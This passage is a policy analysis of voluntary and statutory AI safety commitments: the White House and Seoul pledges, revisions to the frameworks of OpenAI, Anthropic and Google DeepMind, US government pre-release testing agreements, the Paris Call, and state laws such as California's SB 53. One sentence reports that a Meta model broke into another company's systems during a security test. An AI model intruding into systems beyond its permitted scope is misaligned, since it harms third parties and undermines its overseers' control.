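Timing is the easiest explanation to test. When Meta refused the GPAI Code in July 2025, the Commission couldn't fine it for another year, so signing offered little immediate protection. It signed the labelling code just as those rules became enforceable. But the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on the same day, 2 August 2026, and Meta could have signed both codes that summer. The maximum fine is also the same. Neither timing nor the size of the possible fine can therefore explain why it signed only one. (Pride might have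 played a part, since signing the GPAI Code would have meant reversing a very public refusal.)

Cost explains fairly well why the large signatories signed, if it means only the extra cost of the code and not the whole cost of complying with the Act. OpenAI already had a safety framework and published test results for its models, so it and other developers with similar practices would have saved little by staying out. The direct cost of the code would also have been small compared with Meta's revenue, so Meta probably had other reasons for refusing.

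None of the large AI developers appears to have dropped a chapter of the code before enforcement. Platforms, by contrast, seem to have cut their disinformation commitments before the audits began because of legal exposure, which could also have driven developers away from the AI code. The developers may have been more confident that they could keep their promises. They were also less free to drop individual commitments, since a developer can apparently opt out only by chapter, and they did not face independent auditors who were about to check every commitment.

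The content of the duties best explains why xAI and Meta behaved differently from the other American developers. xAI accepted only one of the three chapters, although the same law, regulator and deadline applied to all of them. Meta accepted detailed rules on labelling but none on copyright, documentation or the management of severe risks. Copyright may well be part of the problem for both companies, but Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also train models on huge amounts of data, and they accepted the copyright chapter along with the other duties.

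## Voluntary AI safety commitments with no statute behind them

Frontier AI developers have also made safety promises directly to governments, with no law that rewards them for signing or punishes them for stopping. The best known are the commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. No developer seems to have formally withdrawn from either. They have had little need to, because each company sets out what it will do in its own safety policy, which it can rewrite.

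### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary AI safety commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models by attacking them, share information about risks, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, and help people identify AI-generated content. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

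The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company behind the leaders could have signed and had almost nothing to do. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

The commitments had no procedure for leaving, but the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. The EU's AI Act and several American state laws now deal with some of those issues, so a company could argue that parts of its promise have lapsed. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the companies' commitments.

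The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The 16 original signatories included most of the leading American developers, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20.

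Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In the framework, the company would:

1. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it was adequately reduced;
2. explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds;
3. describe what it would do if a model reached one.

The company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing could keep the risk below a threshold. This promise is much stronger than anything in the White House text, although each company chooses its own thresholds.

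The Seoul commitments have no exit clause either. However, a signatory's "approaches" may evolve as long as it tells the public and gives reasons. This clause refers to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the promise to stop. On a generous reading, a company can therefore replace that promise with a weaker one, publish an explanation and still comply. A stricter reading allows only the methods to change, and nobody has the authority to decide which reading is correct.

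### Did the companies keep their word?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote the most thorough study of the White House commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They gave each of the 16 companies a 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and a 0 if they didn't.

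The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13% (four). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, which may partly explain its result.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average score on that commitment's three indicators was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta, scored zero.

The score measures what outsiders could confirm, so a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The signatories had agreed to publish information about their models' abilities and risks, but not about how they kept the other commitments. A company may also have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some signatories largely don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The low figure for security probably understates what the companies were doing.

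The study had no measurements from before July 2023, so it can't show whether companies with high scores acted because of the commitments or would have done the same anyway. Wang and colleagues found that earlier signatories tended to score higher, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety. As with Climate Challenge, the difference may reflect what kind of company signs early.

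The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, identifies 12 companies with published safety policies. All 12 had signed at Seoul. About eight other signatories had no policy that METR recognised, and they faced no penalty.

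Judging whether a company follows its framework is harder. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available before publishing a report on its safety testing. Time's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) reports that sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google had described the early version as experimental and said it was honouring its commitments. The commitments set no deadline for reporting once a model is available, so Google could defend the delay without disputing the facts.

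Four AI developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

### Changing the promise instead of leaving

Since 2025, the leading developers have revised their safety frameworks several times. Some of the changes loosened a promise and others tightened one.

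| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or lower | April 2025: release a highly capable model only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, but possibly relax the requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause the training of more powerful models if safety measures fall behind | February 2026: delay development if Anthropic is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant |
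| Google DeepMind | February 2025: review the safety case for a model with dangerous capabilities before general release | September 2025: also review large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities |

OpenAI's basic rule for releasing a model changed less than the wording suggests, because the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework also took safeguards into account. The clause about rivals was the more important change. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's severe risks and said it would handle it through other rules.

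The argument for a clause that lets a company relax its safeguards in response to rivals is that one company's restraint may achieve little. If a competitor has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a second company that withholds a similar model loses customers without making anyone much safer. The argument against the clause is that the company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether a rival's actions justify doing so.

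OpenAI attached conditions to relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival. It said it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition matters because two companies with unconditional clauses could each relax their safeguards in response to the other until neither had any left. If every company kept its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it was responding to, safeguards could still fall a long way, but no lower than those of the least careful developer.

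Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause in a footnote. The company might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

In the February 2026 version, Anthropic went further. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that the company no longer thought unilateral commitments made sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". This was a response to free riding, since Anthropic didn't want to accept a burden that others had declined. TikTok's condition on fact-checking was similar, although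 TikTok attached it to someone else's code rather than to a policy of its own.

It is debatable whether Anthropic partially withdrew from the Seoul commitments when it replaced its pledge to pause with one that applies only under certain conditions. It explained its reasons publicly, as signatories had agreed to do. But the old pledge was a fairly direct way of carrying out its promise not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't control. Anthropic remained a signatory, so a count of signatories would not show the change.

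The same revision also committed Anthropic to publishing reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks, a few months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI introduced evidence-based safety arguments called safety cases. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta also revised its framework and said it had tested its Muse Spark model under the updated version before releasing it in April 2026.

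Most of these additions require a company to study or explain a risk. The promises that OpenAI and Anthropic loosened were about when they would hold a model back, which could cost them far more. The additions are still useful, because a review before staff can use a model covers a period when outsiders usually know nothing about it, and a published risk report gives critics something to check.

### Testing by the American government

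The United States has no law that requires developers to let the government test a model before release. It relies on agreements between individual companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first of these in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, so the agreements survived a change of government.

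Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do. This requires considerable trust, but companies also get free expert testing and a chance to fix problems before the public finds them.

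On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Three weeks later, Meta was the only major American developer without a testing agreement, and the administration was pressing it by email to sign, according to the New York Times, as cited in Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). Reuters quotes Meta as saying it was still "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon.

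Meta gave no other public reason for the delay. Kuo (2026), in *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates*, described Meta's negotiations with the Commerce Department as tense, which suggests a disagreement over terms. But Meta had not rejected the idea, whereas it had rejected the GPAI Code a year earlier. It was also only seven weeks behind Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so calling it a "holdout" may make an ordinary negotiation sound like a refusal.

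Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, called the reviews voluntary "at least in name". There was some reason for the caveat, since Reuters also reported that the government had ordered Anthropic earlier in June to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, citing national security. Anthropic had been cooperating with government testing for almost two years, so an agreement didn't protect a company from such orders. But the order showed every developer that the government had other ways to interfere with its business, and a company could reasonably want good relations with the officials who might use them, even without a statute on testing.

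Meta joined the others within six weeks. On 4 August it attended a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and other companies, where those present agreed to a voluntary framework for reviewing models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework carries out the June order and may not be the same as the CAISI agreement Meta had been negotiating. In the same week, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test, though there is no sign that this affected its decision.

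The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. A source told Nolan that the government had not clearly defined either term. Companies may submit a model, preferably nearly finished, for up to 30 days, during which their own employees would have limited access to it. A month's delay could hurt a developer whose rivals are about to release something similar. The delay would hurt less if the rivals had to wait too, so each company has a reason to want the others in the scheme.

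The framework appears not to cover models that anyone can download. A developer could therefore avoid the review by releasing a model's weights, but it would give up much of its control over the model and probably some revenue.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration decided not to publish the framework and had still not done so on 10 September. Outsiders can compare a company's actions with what it promised under a public code, but under this framework a developer could submit fewer models, or submit them later, and only the government and the company would know. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, as saying that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it.

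Critics of regulation were also unhappy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" made in private. He and the campaigners disagree about whether the government should have more power over AI, but both object to rules that outsiders cannot read. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to do the work openly and has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put that into law.

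### New pledges in Washington and Paris

Developers have continued to sign new commitments. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met President Trump and signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The four-point commitment focuses on independent audits and strong internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) also uses the phrase "morally binding" in its headline and calls the standards voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

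The main weakness of the 2023 commitments was that nobody monitored them. Independent audits would go further, but their effect will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether the auditors publish their findings.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and agree to share alerts about serious incidents.

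The Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when outside testing applies. The Seoul commitments at least gave companies a date by which to publish a framework, so anyone could see which of them had missed it. Staying in the Paris Call requires almost nothing of a signatory, so few companies are likely to leave.

Neither American politics nor the burden of compliance explains very well why Google and Meta signed the White House's commitment but not the French president's Paris Call. The American government also stayed out of the Paris Call, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, so the government's absence evidently didn't deter every developer. Google had also signed the GPAI Code, which requires much more of it than the Paris Call does, so it can't have a general objection to European initiatives.

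### State laws that make a company follow its own framework

Some American states have found a way to give these promises legal force without writing the safety rules themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers of the most powerful models that earn more than $500 million a year. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must review it every year.
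2. It must follow the framework it has published.
3. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
4. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include failing to publish the framework, failing to follow it and making false statements about it.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks, but it sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect at the same time. From 2028, it will also require annual independent audits of large developers, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster's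 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's law affects the ways of escaping a promise very differently.

| What the company does | With no statute | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws its framework altogether | It faces criticism | It breaks the law |
| Weakens a commitment in the framework | It may do so, and the Seoul text asks for reasons | It may do so, but must publish its reasons within 30 days |
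| Keeps the commitment but ignores it | It faces criticism if someone finds out | It risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is therefore most effective against nominal adherence, which voluntary codes have handled worst. It does much less about partial withdrawal, because developers can still loosen their thresholds or add a clause about rivals. The law mainly prevents developers from doing so quietly, in effect making the explanation that the Seoul commitments requested a legal duty.

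The law may also encourage vague frameworks. It requires frameworks to cover certain subjects but largely lets each developer decide how much to promise. Specific promises are easier to break, which seems to be partly why platforms cut their disinformation commitments before the audits began. If AI developers react the same way, they are most likely to cut commitments from their frameworks in 2027, before the Illinois audits begin.

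Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps one document for regulators and another for its broader practices. In December 2025 it published a compliance framework for the Californian law and described its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later it removed the pledge to pause from the voluntary policy. A state can enforce the compliance document, but the most ambitious promises may be in the voluntary policy. The ban on false statements may still apply to a company that misdescribes how it manages catastrophic risks, even outside the compliance document.

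The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that only just meets the $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of revenue. A developer could be penalized for several violations at once, and a public finding that it had ignored its own safety framework would probably hurt it more than the fine. Still, the expected saving from obeying (E in the earlier inequality) is modest unless the attorney general acts often.

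OpenAI has proposed similar rules for the whole country. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework would codify recent and pending state laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A developer that already publishes a framework would have little new to do under such a law, while rivals that don't would have to catch up. If Congress also stopped the states from adding their own rules, the developer would have one set to follow instead of a different set in each state.
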